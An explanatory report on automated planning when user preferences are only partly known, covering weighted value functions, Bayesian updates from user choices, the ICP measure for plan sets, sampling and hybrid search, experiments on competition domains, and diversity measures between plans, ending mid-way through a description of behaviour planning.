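# Planning for users whose preferences are only partly known: value functions with a distribution over weights

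## Value functions with unknown weights

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called a planner takes a description of a starting situation, a set of available actions and some goals, and returns a plan, which is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goals. Usually many plans reach the same goals. For example, a traveller can get to a city on a fast, expensive flight or a slow, cheap one. A planner that stops at the first plan it finds may return one that nobody would want, so it needs a way to rank plans, and the ranking should match the user's preferences.

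Users can rarely give a full ranking of their preferences. They can often name what they care about, such as time, cost or safety, but not say exactly how much each matters. The ranking can instead be written as a formula with an unknown weight for each of these concerns. A probability distribution over the weights starts broad and narrows as the user answers questions or makes choices.

### Features, weights and scaling

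A feature is a measurable property of a plan or outcome that the user may care about. If a plan p has features f₁(p), f₂(p) and so on up to fₙ(p), a linear value function scores it as

V(p, w) = w₁f₁(p) + w₂f₂(p) + … + wₙfₙ(p) = Σ wᵢfᵢ(p)

where each weight wᵢ says how much its feature counts. Throughout this section the features are things the user wants to keep small, such as hours and dollars, so no weight is negative and a lower V is better.

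Only the ratios between the weights affect the ranking. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every plan's score by that number and leaves their order alone, so the weights (2, 1) and (200, 100) describe the same preferences. It is convenient to divide each weight by their total, which turns both pairs into (2/3, 1/3) and makes the weights sum to one. With two features a single number is then enough. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2012), in *Generating Diverse Plans to Handle Unknown and Partially Known User Preferences*, use this form for plans that take time and cost money:

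V(p, w) = w × time(p) + (1 − w) × cost(p), with w between 0 and 1

The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate. If time has twice the weight of cost, the user would accept up to two more units of cost to save one unit of time. Multi-attribute utility theory, the branch of decision analysis that studies choices between options with several features, starts from the question of how much of one objective a person would give up for a fixed improvement in another. Keeney and Raiffa (1993) discuss this question in *Tradeoffs Under Certainty*, a chapter of their textbook on the subject. The ratio depends on the units. Someone who switches from dollars to cents has to divide the weight on cost by a hundred to describe the same user, which is one reason a uniform prior over weights is less neutral than it looks.

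People who agree on which features matter can disagree completely about how much of one to give up for another. In *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, Keeney (1976) imagines one group that would sacrifice all the fish in a stream for an additional 1,000-megawatt power plant and a second group that would not give up one per cent of the fish for it.

The linear form is a fairly strong assumption. Keeney works with the more general additive form Σ kᵢuᵢ(xᵢ), in which each feature xᵢ passes through its own curve uᵢ and the scaling constants kᵢ act as weights. The linear function is the special case where all the curves are straight lines, so the eleventh hour of a journey is as bad as the second. Even the additive form requires that the trade-off between two features not depend on the levels of the others. A traveller who would pay $125 to save an hour by day, but nothing to save an hour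 asleep on a night flight, violates that condition. Under slightly weaker conditions, Keeney's theorem for three or more features allows one alternative, a multiplicative form with an extra constant for the interaction between features. He also thought that either form could be a good approximation when the conditions do not hold exactly.

When outcomes are uncertain, a function's average over the possible outcomes must also rank gambles correctly. A function that meets this requirement is called a utility function, while a value function in the narrow sense only has to rank outcomes that are certain. Keeney compares a sure loss of half the fish in a stream with an even chance of losing all or none. The expected loss is the same, but he expects most people to prefer the sure loss.

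### Four states of knowledge

In the simplest case the planner has the weights. This has been the assumption in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard notation for planning problems, since Fox and Long (2003), in *pddl2.1*, added an optional plan metric, a formula for judging plans. In one of their examples, a car and a truck swap cities, and the metric minimises twice the car's fuel plus the truck's fuel. The formula can be any arithmetic expression, linear or not, but it can only use quantities that the problem description tracks, so a planner can't minimise distance if the actions record only fuel. Fox and Long note that the same start and goals can have entirely different best plans under different metrics. However, this happens only if features conflict. On their road map, the car needs at least 70 units of fuel and the truck at least 35, and neither vehicle's route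 affects the other's, so the best plan is the same for any positive weights.

PDDL3 extended the scheme to goals that a plan may violate. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, assign each such goal a numerical penalty. In their worked example, three preferences carry penalties of 10, 5 and 1. A plan that violates the preferences worth 10 and 1 scores 11, and a plan that violates those worth 5 and 1 scores 6, so the second plan is better. The metric requires all three numbers, but their exact values hardly matter for this comparison. Both plans incur the penalty of 1, so the second plan is better for any user who minds violating the 10-point preference more than the 5-point one.

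Most of what follows concerns the case where the features are known but the weights are uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues observe that users find it hard to state an exact trade-off but can more easily say which of two features matters more. A business executive, for example, may care more about a flight's duration than its price. They treat the weights as random variables with a known distribution. If there is no information about the weights, the planner can start with a uniform distribution and improve it through later contact with the user.

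Sometimes even the features the user cares about are unknown, so there is no formula to put weights into. For this situation, Nguyen and colleagues build sets of plans that differ in their actions or in the states they pass through, in the hope that one of them will suit the user.

Nguyen and colleagues warn against confusing a user who has no preferences with one whose preferences the planner has not learnt. For an indifferent user, every plan that reaches the goals is equally good, so the planner can return the first one it finds. The linear function would represent this user by setting every weight to zero, the only set of weights that cannot be scaled to sum to one. A uniform distribution over scaled weights therefore describes users who all have preferences but weigh the criteria differently.

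### Two flights

Suppose that flight A has time 2 and cost 8, and flight B has time 6 and cost 3. To make the units concrete, let time be in hours and cost in hundreds of dollars. With weight w on time,

V(A, w) = 2w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 6w

V(B, w) = 6w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 3w

Flight A is better when 8 − 6w < 3 + 3w, or w > 5/9. This means A suits anyone who values an hour at more than $125, since it saves four hours for an extra $500.

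Under a uniform prior on the interval from 0 to 1, w exceeds 5/9 with probability 4/9, so flight A is better with probability 4/9 and flight B with probability 5/9. If the planner has to book one flight without asking, it can compare expected scores. Because V is linear in w, a flight's expected score is its score at the mean weight. At w = 1/2, A scores 5 and B scores 4.5, so the planner books B, which has the lower and therefore better score. A user who cares only about time then gets a score of 6 when 2 was possible. Showing both flights would have avoided this loss. Integrated Convex Preference (ICP) measures the advantage of offering a set of options by averaging the best score in the set over the distribution of weights.

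A little information about w can considerably change the probability that A is the better flight. If the user says only that an hour matters more than a hundred dollars, w must be above 1/2. If we then treat all values between 1/2 and 1 as equally likely, A is the better flight with probability 8/9.

Now suppose instead that the user sees both flights and picks A. If the user chose without error, every w below 5/9 is ruled out. The posterior is then uniform on the interval from 5/9 to 1, with mean 7/9, where A scores about 3.3 and B about 5.3. The choice also changes the estimates for flights the user has not seen. Consider a flight C with time 1 and cost 12, which beats A when w is above 4/5. The probability of that rises from 0.20 before the choice to 0.45 after it, because the weights above 4/5 make up a larger share of the remaining interval. C still scores slightly worse than A on average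 (3.44 against 3.33), but it is now worth asking the user about.

### Learning from answers

The general rule for such updates is Bayes' rule. If P(w) is the prior density and P(answer | w) is the probability that a user with weights w would give the observed answer, the posterior is

P(w | answer) = P(answer | w) P(w) / ∫ P(answer | w′) P(w′) dw′

The integral in the denominator only makes the posterior add up to one. P(answer | w) contains all the assumptions about how people answer, and two versions of it are common in this field.

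The error-free model gives probability 1 to the answer that the value function implies and 0 to the other. With linear value functions, preferring A to B means that Σ wᵢ[fᵢ(A) − fᵢ(B)] is less than zero, so each answer rules out the weights on one side of a flat boundary. A uniform prior stays uniform over the remaining weights.

Reasoning about such regions predates its use in planning. Hazen (1986), in *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory*, studied utility functions whose scaling constants are known only through what a person's earlier preference statements imply. He asked whether the statements are consistent, whether they already imply that one outcome is preferred to another, and whether a particular outcome could still be the best. In the flight example, suppose flight D has time 5 and cost 5, so that it scores 5 whatever the weights.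 A beats D whenever w is above 1/2, and the user's choice of A over B implies that w is above 5/9, so the planner can infer that the user prefers A to D without asking. B can no longer be the best flight, but C still can. If the user then chose D over A, no value of w would fit both choices.

A contradiction like that might come from a slip, a change of mind or a feature missing from the formula, and the error-free model gives no way to distinguish them. Worse, a slip that causes no contradiction goes unnoticed and permanently rules out the user's true weights, even if every later answer is correct.

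The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which bears the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It makes the better plan the more likely choice without making it certain:

P(A preferred to B | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(β[V(A, w) − V(B, w)]))

The number β, zero or greater, measures how reliably the user answers. At β = 0 the user picks each plan with probability 1/2, and as β grows the model approaches the error-free one. Mistakes are most likely when the two plans score almost the same, which seems roughly right for people choosing between flights. With β = 1, a user who cares only about time picks A with probability 0.98, a user with w = 1/2 picks it with probability 0.38, and a user who cares only about cost picks it with probability below 0.01.

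After the user picks A, the Bradley–Terry posterior still places about 17 per cent of its probability below 5/9, and its mean is about 0.74 instead of the 0.78 given by a hard cutoff at that point. A later choice of D over A would shift the posterior towards lower weights without ruling out every weight. This tolerance for error slows learning and adds a parameter that somebody has to choose or estimate. The formula also treats errors as independent chance events, so if a user misread prices the same way every time, the posterior would concentrate further on the wrong weights with each answer.

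Nguyen and colleagues point out that much of the work on preference elicitation assumes the options to be compared are given or easy to produce, whereas a planner may need a long computation to find each plan it shows. They therefore present one set of plans and leave the final choice to the user, instead of generating new plans for a long series of questions.

In the noisy model, the overall size of the weights measures how consistently the user chooses, while the ranking of plans still depends only on the ratios between weights. Only the product of β and the weights enters the formula, so weights of (2, 1) with β = 1 give exactly the same answer probabilities as weights of (2/3, 1/3) with β = 3. If the weights are scaled to sum to one, β measures the user's consistency instead.

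## A temporal planner that trades time against cost

If a planner has the user's weights, the solution to a planning problem is the plan with the best score. Without the weights, it isn't obvious what counts as a solution, as Nguyen points out in his doctoral dissertation, *Planning with Incomplete User Preferences and Domain Models* (2014). Nguyen, Do and colleagues proposed in *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (2009) that the planner return a small set of plans that represents the available trade-offs, and let the user pick one. The 2012 article by Nguyen and colleagues explains in full how to score and search for such a set.

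The planner handles temporal planning problems, where every action has a duration and a cost. A plan's time is its makespan, the total time it takes to execute, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. In most applications, faster plans cost more. As in the flight example, the value function V(p, w) puts weight w on time and 1 − w on cost, and h(w) is the planner's probability density for w.

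### Why a small set

Nguyen and colleagues fix a maximum number of plans, k, and look for the best set of at most that size. They don't show the user the whole Pareto set because even a single plan can take a long time to find, and it is unclear whether a user could inspect a long list of plans well enough to find the right one.

One could also question the user until the weights are known precisely enough to compute a single plan. Some systems show a few examples, let the user criticise them, revise their estimate of the preferences and show new examples. For a planner, each round means more long searches, so Nguyen and colleagues prefer a single set of plans, where the user waits once and makes one choice. In their experiments the planner had ten minutes to find up to ten plans. At that rate, a dialogue with ten rounds of new plans would take 100 minutes of computation.

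The objection applies mainly to alternating between planning and asking, and less to questions that need no new plans. Before it starts to search, a planner can ask the user whether an hour matters more than a hundred dollars, and the answer narrows h(w) with very little computation. It can also ask the user to compare two plans it has already found. A planner could ask a few questions like the first at the start and offer a set of plans at the end.

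A planner that returns a set of plans also does not have to choose a single plan based on a pessimistic assumption about the weights, as methods such as minimax regret do.

### Scoring a set of plans

To compare sets, Nguyen and colleagues borrow the Integrated Preference Function (IPF), which Carlyle and colleagues introduced in operations research in 2003 to compare sets of solutions to problems with several objectives. The IPF assumes that a user with weights w will pick the plan in the set P that scores best under those weights. If p_w is that plan, the IPF averages its score over the distribution of weights:

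IPF(P) = ∫ h(w) V(p_w, w) dw

The value function can have any form for which the integral exists. If it is a weighted sum whose weights are non-negative and add up to one, the measure is called Integrated Convex Preference (ICP).

With two features the ICP is easy to compute. Each plan's score is a straight line in w, so the interval from 0 to 1 splits into segments, and one plan is best throughout each segment. Suppose that the segments end at w₀ = 0, w₁, w₂ and so on up to w_m = 1, and that plan pᵢ, with time tᵢ and cost cᵢ, is best between wᵢ₋₁ and wᵢ. Then

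ICP(P) = Σᵢ ∫ h(w) [w tᵢ + (1 − w) cᵢ] dw, with the i-th integral running from wᵢ₋₁ to wᵢ

Nguyen and colleagues give three reasons for using this measure.

The first argument comes from decision theory. Showing a set of plans is an action with uncertain consequences, because the planner can't predict which plan the user will pick. The probability that the user picks a given plan is the probability that w falls in its segment, and the IPF is the expected score of the plan they pick. Showing the set with the lowest IPF is therefore the rational choice given the information the planner currently has. This argument depends on how accurate h is, and it assumes that the user can find the best plan in the set without effort or error.

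Second, the measure is consistent with Pareto dominance between sets. If, for every plan in set A, set B contains a plan at least as good on both features, then B's IPF is no higher than A's. This holds for every density h and, for the ICP, also for any scaling of the features. Changing the prior can therefore reverse the ranking of two sets only when neither dominates the other.

The third reason is that adding a plan to a set never raises the set's IPF, and the set of all plans that are best for some w has the lowest possible IPF. A planner can therefore use the measure to track its progress as it searches. This property also makes the limit k necessary. The ICP doesn't account for the time a user spends reading plans, so by this measure a list of a thousand plans is never worse than a list of ten taken from it.

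Nguyen and colleagues also cite 2005 tests by Fowler and colleagues on scheduling problems. Fowler and colleagues found that the ICP ranked solution sets much as a person would when looking at them on a graph, while other measures could misjudge them.

### Seven plans

The running example in the 2012 article has seven plans. The scores in the fourth column come from substituting each plan's time and cost into V.

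| Plan | Time | Cost | V(p, w) | Best of the seven when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 4 | 25 | 25 − 21w | w is above 10/13 |
| p2 | 6 | 22 | 22 − 16w | never |
| p3 | 7 | 15 | 15 − 8w | w is between 2/3 and 10/13 |
| p4 | 8 | 20 | 20 − 12w | never |
| p5 | 10 | 12 | 12 − 2w | never |
| p6 | 11 | 14 | 14 − 3w | never |
| p7 | 12 | 5 | 5 + 7w | w is below 2/3 |

Plan p3 is faster and cheaper than p4, and p5 is faster and cheaper than p6, which rules out p4 and p6. The other five plans form the Pareto set.

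We find the lower convex hull by starting at w = 0, where only cost counts and p7 is best, and then increasing w. As w rises, p7's score gets worse and the scores of the faster plans improve. Plan p3 becomes best after w = 2/3, where 15 − 8w = 5 + 7w. Plan p1 becomes best after w = 10/13, or about 0.769, where 25 − 21w = 15 − 8w. The hull therefore consists of p7, p3 and p1.

Plans p2 and p5 are in the Pareto set but are not best for any value of w. p2 beats p3 only when w is above 7/8 and p1 only when w is below 3/5, so it can't beat both. Similarly, p5 beats p3 only when w is below 1/2 and p7 only when w is above 7/9.

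Under a uniform prior h(w) = 1, so the ICP of the hull is the sum of three integrals:

∫ (5 + 7w) dw from 0 to 2/3 ≈ 4.89

∫ (15 − 8w) dw from 2/3 to 10/13 ≈ 0.95

∫ (25 − 21w) dw from 10/13 to 1 ≈ 1.48

These add up to about 7.32. The length of each segment is also the probability that a user will choose its plan, which is 0.67 for p7, 0.10 for p3 and 0.23 for p1.

We can use the same arithmetic to see how much each extra plan is worth. If the planner could show only one plan, the best choice would be p7, with an expected score of 8.5. Showing p7 and p1 lowers the ICP to 7.36, and adding p3 lowers it only to 7.32. Plan p3 is hardly worth showing because few users would choose it, and those who would can get a nearly equal score from p7 or p1.

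A set with a lower ICP is not always more likely to contain the better plan for a randomly drawn w. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011) claimed otherwise in *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, a longer manuscript with the same title as the conference paper, but the 2012 article leaves this claim out. In the example, {p2, p5} has an ICP of 10.43 and {p1, p3} has one of 10.65, yet {p2, p5} offers the better plan only when w is below 1/2, which happens exactly half the time. If the prior favoured time very slightly, {p1, p3} would be more likely to contain the better plan but would still have the higher ICP. This is possible because the ICP averages scores, so a set can have the lower ICP even if it offers the worse plan more often, as long as that plan is only slightly worse.

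p2 and p5 are absent from the hull because V is linear. The IPF permits other forms, and Nguyen and colleagues mention the weighted Tchebycheff function, which scores a plan by its largest weighted shortfall from the best available value on any feature. Here those best values are a time of 4 and a cost of 5. A user with this kind of value function and w = 0.54 would prefer p5 to the other six plans, because it is not very bad on either feature. A planner that assumes a linear function would leave p5 out.

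Nguyen and colleagues say their linear form is limited because it cannot represent a trade-off that changes with circumstances, such as one that differs between day and night flights. They also assume that the list of features is complete. PDDL3, a planning language with penalties for violated preferences, could accommodate uncertain penalties in the same way as uncertain weights, but Nguyen and colleagues don't know how to represent incomplete knowledge of the language's other constructs.

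### Three ways to search for the set

In the example, all seven plans were available from the start. A real planner has to find plans one at a time, and Nguyen and colleagues consider three ways to do this.

The simplest method is sampling. The planner draws k values of the weight w from the distribution h, searches for the plan that minimises V at each value, and then removes duplicate and dominated plans. Existing planning methods are enough for this, since each search has a fully specified value function.

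However, each search takes no account of the plans already found. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a planner that has found p2 and p5 and then draws w = 0.8. At that weight p1 scores 8.2 and p7 scores 10.6, so the planner adds p1. The resulting set has an ICP of about 10.05, whereas adding p7 would have given about 7.71. Plan p1 is better for the sampled user, but most users in the distribution have lower values of w, and neither p2 nor p5 suits them well.

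A planner that always found the optimal plan would never produce p2 or p5, because neither is optimal for any w. The difficulty would remain, however, because if k is 2 and the sampled weights are 0.7 and 0.8, the planner returns p3 and p1, with an ICP of 10.65, although the ICP of p7 and p1 is only 7.36.

The draws also don't depend on where a particular problem's switching points lie. Every draw below 2/3 returns p7. With ten independent draws from the uniform prior, there is about a 34 per cent chance that none lands in p3's short segment and about a 7 per cent chance that none lands in p1's. Missing p3 would hardly matter here, but missing p1 would raise the ICP from 7.32 to 7.67.

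The second method, sequential ICP search, takes the plans already found into account. It begins with an empty set and at each step looks for the plan that, when added, would give the set the lowest ICP. On the seven plans, an exact version picks p7, then p1, then p3, and so finds the hull in three steps.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on the first plans found. In their illustration, the search starts with p2, adds p5 and never gets close to the hull. An exact search wouldn't choose p5, because adding p7 to p2 lowers the ICP to about 7.7, while adding p5 lowers it only to about 10.4. But their planner is heuristic. It explores a small part of an enormous space of plans and accepts good ones without a guarantee that they are the best. The warning therefore applies to their planner, though the example somewhat overstates the method's fault.

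The hybrid method uses sampling to get a sensible start. It takes the maximum number of plans k, a smaller number k₀ and a time limit, and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw k₀ values of w from h.
2. Search for a good plan at each value and put these plans in the set.
3. Search for a further plan that lowers the ICP of the set, and add it.
4. Repeat step 3 until the set has k plans or the time runs out, then return the set.

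Step 3 accepts any plan that lowers the ICP, so the planner doesn't have to prove that it has found the best possible addition.

### Changing the planner

Nguyen and colleagues built all three methods on Metric-LPG, a planner that repairs flawed plans step by step. An action in the partial plan may lack a precondition, as when a truck is due to leave before anyone has loaded it. Metric-LPG picks one flaw and considers repairing it by either inserting an action that supplies the missing condition or removing the action that needs it. It estimates how good each repair is, makes the most promising one and repeats the process until no flaws are left.

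The estimate for a repair combines a search cost and an execution cost. The search cost is the number of actions that a simplified plan would need to fix the flaws the repair creates, and the execution cost is the total cost of those actions. Two coefficients set their relative importance, so the user can steer the program towards finding some plan quickly or finding a good one.

The same procedure works with sampled weights. For each sampled w, the program writes w × makespan + (1 − w) × total cost into the problem description as the formula to minimise, then runs Metric-LPG in the mode that keeps looking for better plans.

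For the sequential and hybrid methods, Nguyen and colleagues replace the execution cost with an estimate of the ICP. The program takes the partial plan after a candidate repair, adds the simplified plan that would fix its remaining flaws, and treats the result as a finished plan. It estimates the makespan by working out when each missing condition would become true and carrying those times forward through the plan, and the cost by adding up the costs of the actions. It then computes the ICP of the plans already found together with this provisional one. A repair looks good if it leads towards a plan that would improve the set, which may be quite different from a plan that is good on its own.

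With two features, calculating the ICP takes negligible time compared with the search. This would change with more features, because the time to compute the IPF grows roughly exponentially with their number. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this as a limit of the method. They add that search heuristics designed specifically for the ICP could probably improve on their modification of Metric-LPG.

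### Experiments

The tests used three standard domains from the International Planning Competitions, with 20 problems in each. In ZenoTravel, aircraft carry people between cities. In DriverLog, drivers and trucks deliver packages. In Depots, trucks and hoists move and stack crates. Nguyen and colleagues added costs to the actions but made no other changes to the problems. Each method had ten minutes per problem to find up to ten plans. Sampling drew ten values of w, and the hybrid drew three before it switched to ICP search. Because Metric-LPG makes random choices, they ran it three times on each problem and averaged the results. They left the sequential method out of the reported comparisons because the hybrid did better on almost every problem.

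The first experiment tested whether taking the distribution of w into account helps at all. The baselines were two modes of the LPG planner that ignore the distribution: a fast mode run with different random seeds, and a diverse mode that looks for plans with different actions. With a uniform prior, sampling achieved a lower ICP than the fast mode on 59 of the 60 problems and than the diverse mode on 56. The hybrid achieved a lower ICP on 60 and 57 problems, respectively.

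These margins are large, but the two new methods are designed to lower the ICP, while the baselines do not take it into account. The results show that the search works as intended, but the experiments involved no people, so they did not test whether real users would prefer the plans.

The results for sampling and the hybrid were closer. The comparison covered a uniform distribution and two triangular ones, one peaking at w = 0.2, where the user probably cares more about cost, and the other at w = 0.8, where the user probably cares more about time. Each cell below gives the number of problems on which the hybrid had the lower ICP, the number of ties, and the number on which sampling did.

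| Domain | Uniform | Peak at 0.2 | Peak at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZenoTravel | 15 / 0 / 5 | 11 / 2 / 7 | 13 / 1 / 6 |
| DriverLog | 11 / 3 / 6 | 8 / 2 / 10 | 9 / 3 / 8 |
| Depots | 11 / 3 / 6 | 12 / 4 / 4 | 12 / 2 / 6 |

The counts are based on the ICP values that Nguyen and colleagues print for every problem. In their prose, they describe two cells slightly differently, giving the hybrid 10 wins in ZenoTravel with the peak at 0.2 and mentioning one tie in DriverLog with the peak at 0.8.

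The hybrid won 102 of the 180 comparisons and sampling won 58. Many of the differences were tiny. On the first ZenoTravel problem with the uniform prior, for example, the hybrid's ICP was 839.98 and sampling's was 840.00. With that prior, the hybrid's median improvement across all 20 problems in a domain was under 2 per cent in ZenoTravel and under half a per cent in DriverLog and Depots. A few differences were large. The hybrid lowered the ICP by about 20 per cent on the sixth ZenoTravel problem but raised it by about 45 per cent on the fifteenth.

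Most of the hybrid's losses in ZenoTravel and DriverLog came on the larger problems. Nguyen and colleagues found that on many of these the search for the first three plans used up most of the ten minutes, leaving little time to improve the set. They suggest that the results were weaker with the triangular distributions because, when w is already known fairly well, a few sampled weights near the peak may be enough. On this evidence, the hybrid is worth its extra complexity when the weights are very uncertain and there is time to spare.

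The hybrid's plans generally covered a wider range of trade-offs. Its sets had the larger standard deviation of makespan in 98 comparisons, against 60 for sampling, and of cost in 92, against 63. It also tended to contribute more plans to the lower convex hull when Nguyen and colleagues pooled the plans from both methods. But a larger share of the hull doesn't guarantee a lower ICP. On the fourteenth ZenoTravel problem, the hybrid contributed more plans to the hull under all three distributions but had the lower ICP only with the peak at 0.8. A plan on the hull adds little to the expected score if it is best for only a very small range of weights, as p3 is in the example.

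A further test checked whether the plans respond to the distribution. If the user probably cares more about time, the planner should return faster plans. With sampling, median makespan was lower with the peak at 0.8 on 35 problems and lower with the peak at 0.2 on 17. Median cost also changed in the right direction, and was lower with the peak at 0.2 on 34 problems and lower with the peak at 0.8 on 20. The hybrid responded correctly on makespan, by 30 problems to 17, but slightly the wrong way on cost, by 20 to 24. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the hybrid's sets tend to be more sensitive to the user's preferences than those from sampling, but these counts of medians suggest the opposite.

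### What the user's choice reveals

When a user picks a plan from the set, the choice provides information about w. Nguyen and colleagues propose using it to update h(w) by Bayesian methods, so that the planner improves over repeated interactions with the same person. They leave this to future work, but the seven plans are enough to illustrate the update.

Suppose that the planner starts from a uniform prior and shows p1, p3 and p7. If the user always picks the plan with the best score, a choice of p7 means that w is below 2/3, a choice of p3 means that it is between 2/3 and 0.769, and a choice of p1 means that it is above 0.769. The posterior is uniform on that interval. A choice of p3 narrows w to about a tenth of its original range, while a choice of p7 rules out only a third. On average, the remaining interval is about half as long as the original, so the planner learns roughly as much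 as it would from one well-placed yes-or-no question about w.

This information comes too late for the current problem, because the user already has the best of the seven plans, but it can help with the next one. Suppose the next problem is to choose between the two flights from the earlier example, where flight A is better when w is above 5/9, and that time and cost are in the same units as for the seven plans. A user who picked p1 or p3 will want flight A, so the planner needn't ask. For a user who picked p7, flight B is better with probability 5/6.

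These conclusions assume that users choose without error, and the inference from a choice of p3 is particularly sensitive to that assumption. In the middle of its segment, p3 scores about 9.3 and both alternatives score about 10. If we extend the Bradley–Terry model to three options and set β = 1, a user with that value of w would pick p3 only about half the time. Some users with weights outside the segment would also pick p3. After a choice of p3, the posterior probability that w lies between 0.667 and 0.769 is therefore only about 35 per cent, compared with 100 per cent under the error-free model.

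A set with a low ICP gives the user a good plan now, but the user's choice from it may reveal little about their preferences. With the seven plans, for example, two-thirds of users would pick p7, and that choice would not show whether their w is 0.1 or 0.6. Nguyen and colleagues note that a planner that learns over time would have to account for both the computation needed to generate plans and how it presents them, and that earlier work on learning from people's decisions took those decisions as given.

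## Diverse plans when the features are unknown

Computing the ICP, the expected score of the best plan in a set, requires a value function, and writing a value function requires knowing the features. Suppose a planner schedules deliveries for a new customer and has no information about whether she cares about time, cost, noise or which driver comes to the door. Nguyen and colleagues still want the planner to offer her a small set of plans, so they need another way to judge a set.

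When the features a user cares about are unknown, a planner can instead generate a diverse set of plans. Those features probably depend on the basic elements of a plan, such as its actions, which fix its time and cost, and the states it passes through, which determine which goals it meets. If the plans differ widely in these elements, they may also differ widely in the unknown features, and one of them may come close to what the user wants. The method rests on the assumption that plans with different elements are less likely to be equally preferred.

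### Three distances between plans

The simplest distance compares actions. If A(p) is the set of actions in plan p, the distance between plans p and q is

δₐ(p, q) = 1 − |A(p) ∩ A(q)| / |A(p) ∪ A(q)|

The fraction is the number of actions the plans share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The distance is 0 for plans with the same actions and 1 for plans with none in common. If two plans have three actions each and share two, they contain four different actions in total, so their distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

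The second distance applies the same formula to causal links. A causal link records that one action produces a fact that a later action needs. The third distance compares the plans' states step by step and averages the share of facts on which they differ. If one plan is longer, the program can either count each extra state as completely different or compare it with the shorter plan's final state.

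Plans are easiest to compare by their actions, but a list of actions contains no information about the problem. States allow comparisons between quite different kinds of plan, though a program has to simulate each plan to find its states. Comparing causal links requires a model of every action's preconditions and effects.

Nguyen and colleagues measure the diversity of a set of plans by the smallest distance between any two of them. The task is then to find k plans that are all at least a chosen distance d apart.

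### Testing the assumption

Nguyen and colleagues support the assumption with a short probability argument. They sort plans into layers, with the user's favourites in the top layer. Their example has five plans, with two in the top layer, two in the second and one in the third. If the planner shows two plans from the same layer, they are either both favourites or both second-layer plans, so the chance that the pair contains a favourite is 1/2. If it shows two plans from different layers, six of the eight possible pairs contain a favourite, so the chance rises to 3/4.

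The comparison makes the benefit look larger than it is. A pair drawn at random from all five plans contains a favourite with probability 7/10, so requiring different layers adds only five percentage points. The result also depends on how the plans fall into layers. Suppose the user prefers one of the second-layer plans to the other, so that each has its own layer. The two favourites are then the only pair from a single layer, so a same-layer pair always contains a favourite, while a pair from different layers does so with probability 6/9. The argument for different layers is safer when the user has a single favourite, because no pair from one layer can contain it.

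Even then, the planner has access only to the actions, not the layers, and a difference in actions may be a poor guide to a difference in preference. Two trips that use the same taxis but differ in the earlier choice between the fast, expensive flight A and the slow, cheap flight B have an action distance of only 0.5. Now suppose two trips follow the same route with different airlines and different taxi firms, but the times and fares are equal. These trips share no actions, so their distance is 1, yet a user who cares about time and cost has no reason to prefer either.

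The assumption only concerns what is likely, so this doesn't refute it. A user who collects air miles might care a great deal about the airline. But planning problems often contain interchangeable objects. If ten identical trucks start at the same depot, every plan that uses one truck has ten versions with no actions in common. A planner that maximises action distance could return all ten as a very diverse set.

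### GP-CSP and LPG-d

Nguyen and colleagues first tested the distances on GP-CSP, a planner that turns a planning problem into a set of variables and constraints. Each variable stands for a fact that must hold at some step, and its value is the action that makes the fact true. To get a diverse set, the planner finds one plan, adds a constraint that the next must be at least d away from it, and repeats. This greedy method solved many more problems than searching for all k plans at once, although some choices of first plan can make the later ones impossible to find.

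Nguyen and colleagues compared the greedy method with a random search that used no distance constraints. They tested both on six small delivery problems, with many combinations of d and k on each. The second column below shows their published greedy figures for each problem divided by the random ones, a ratio calculated for this report.

| Distance | Lowest and highest ratio to random search | Average ratio | Settings of d and k solved |
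|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0.76 to 9.7 | 4.25 | 237 |
| States | 2.7 to 16 | 7.31 | 462 |
| Causal links | 0.33 to 7.0 | 2.79 | 565 |

Greedy sets were on average 4.25, 7.31 and 2.79 times as diverse as random ones, but the results varied a lot, and random search did better in three of the 18 comparisons. The ratios also favour the greedy method, since they divide the largest d at which it could find a set by the average distance in the random sets. It reached that d with sets of only two or three plans, and it is easier to keep two plans far apart than six. The gain in speed is clearer. On the hardest problem, greedy search with action distance took about three minutes per plan, while random search took about 102.

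Action distance was the hardest to enforce, so it has the fewest solved settings. But plans with different actions usually differ in their states and causal links too. When the program enforced action distance, the plans were on average 1.26 times as far apart in states as in actions, and nearly twice as far apart in causal links. When it enforced state distance, the plans were only about half as far apart in actions as in states.

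For larger problems, Nguyen and colleagues modified the plan-repair program LPG. Their version, LPG-d, penalises repairs that bring the new plan closer to a reference plan chosen from those already found. Two plans can score as diverse simply because one contains many extra actions, so in the main tests each plan had to contribute at least a third of the required distance. They tried 266 combinations of the required distance d and the number of plans k, with k up to 32, on one problem from each of four domains. Within five minutes per combination, LPG-d solved 161 in DriverLog, 242 in Satellite, 252 in Storage and 210 in FloorTile. The changes to the search also seem to help, since on one delivery problem LPG-d solved 176 combinations, against 107 for ordinary LPG run repeatedly.

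None of these numbers measures whether a user finds a plan she likes. They show that a planner can produce plans that are far apart by the distance it was set to enforce, but all 32 plans in such a set could be too slow for her. The earlier comparison, in which sampling the weights nearly always gave a lower ICP than LPG's diverse mode, comes closest to testing usefulness. The simulated user in that comparison cared about time and cost, which the diverse mode ignored, so different actions were a weak substitute for known features. Comparing the diverse mode with LPG's fast mode would test the assumption more directly, by showing whether spreading out the actions lowers the ICP at all.

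### Letting the modeller name the features

The modeller of a planning problem often has some idea of which differences between plans matter, even if the planner lacks this information. In *Behaviour Planning*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2024) let the modeller state the features along which plans should differ. They object that a distance function reduces everything relevant to one number, from which nobody can explain why two plans are different.

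Abdelwahed and colleagues use the example of a planetary rover mission that must collect a soil sample, a rock sample and an image. The modeller cares about the order of the three tasks and about how many rovers take part. There are six possible orders and either one or two rovers, which makes twelve combinations. They call each combination a behaviour, and they measure the diversity of a set of plans by counting the behaviours it covers. This count can reverse the ranking that distances give. One set of three plans scores higher than another on normalised action distance (0.81 against 0.55) and on state distance, but it covers two behaviours while the other covers three.

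The planner, called Forbid Behaviour Iterative (FBI), works in a loop:

1. Find a plan.
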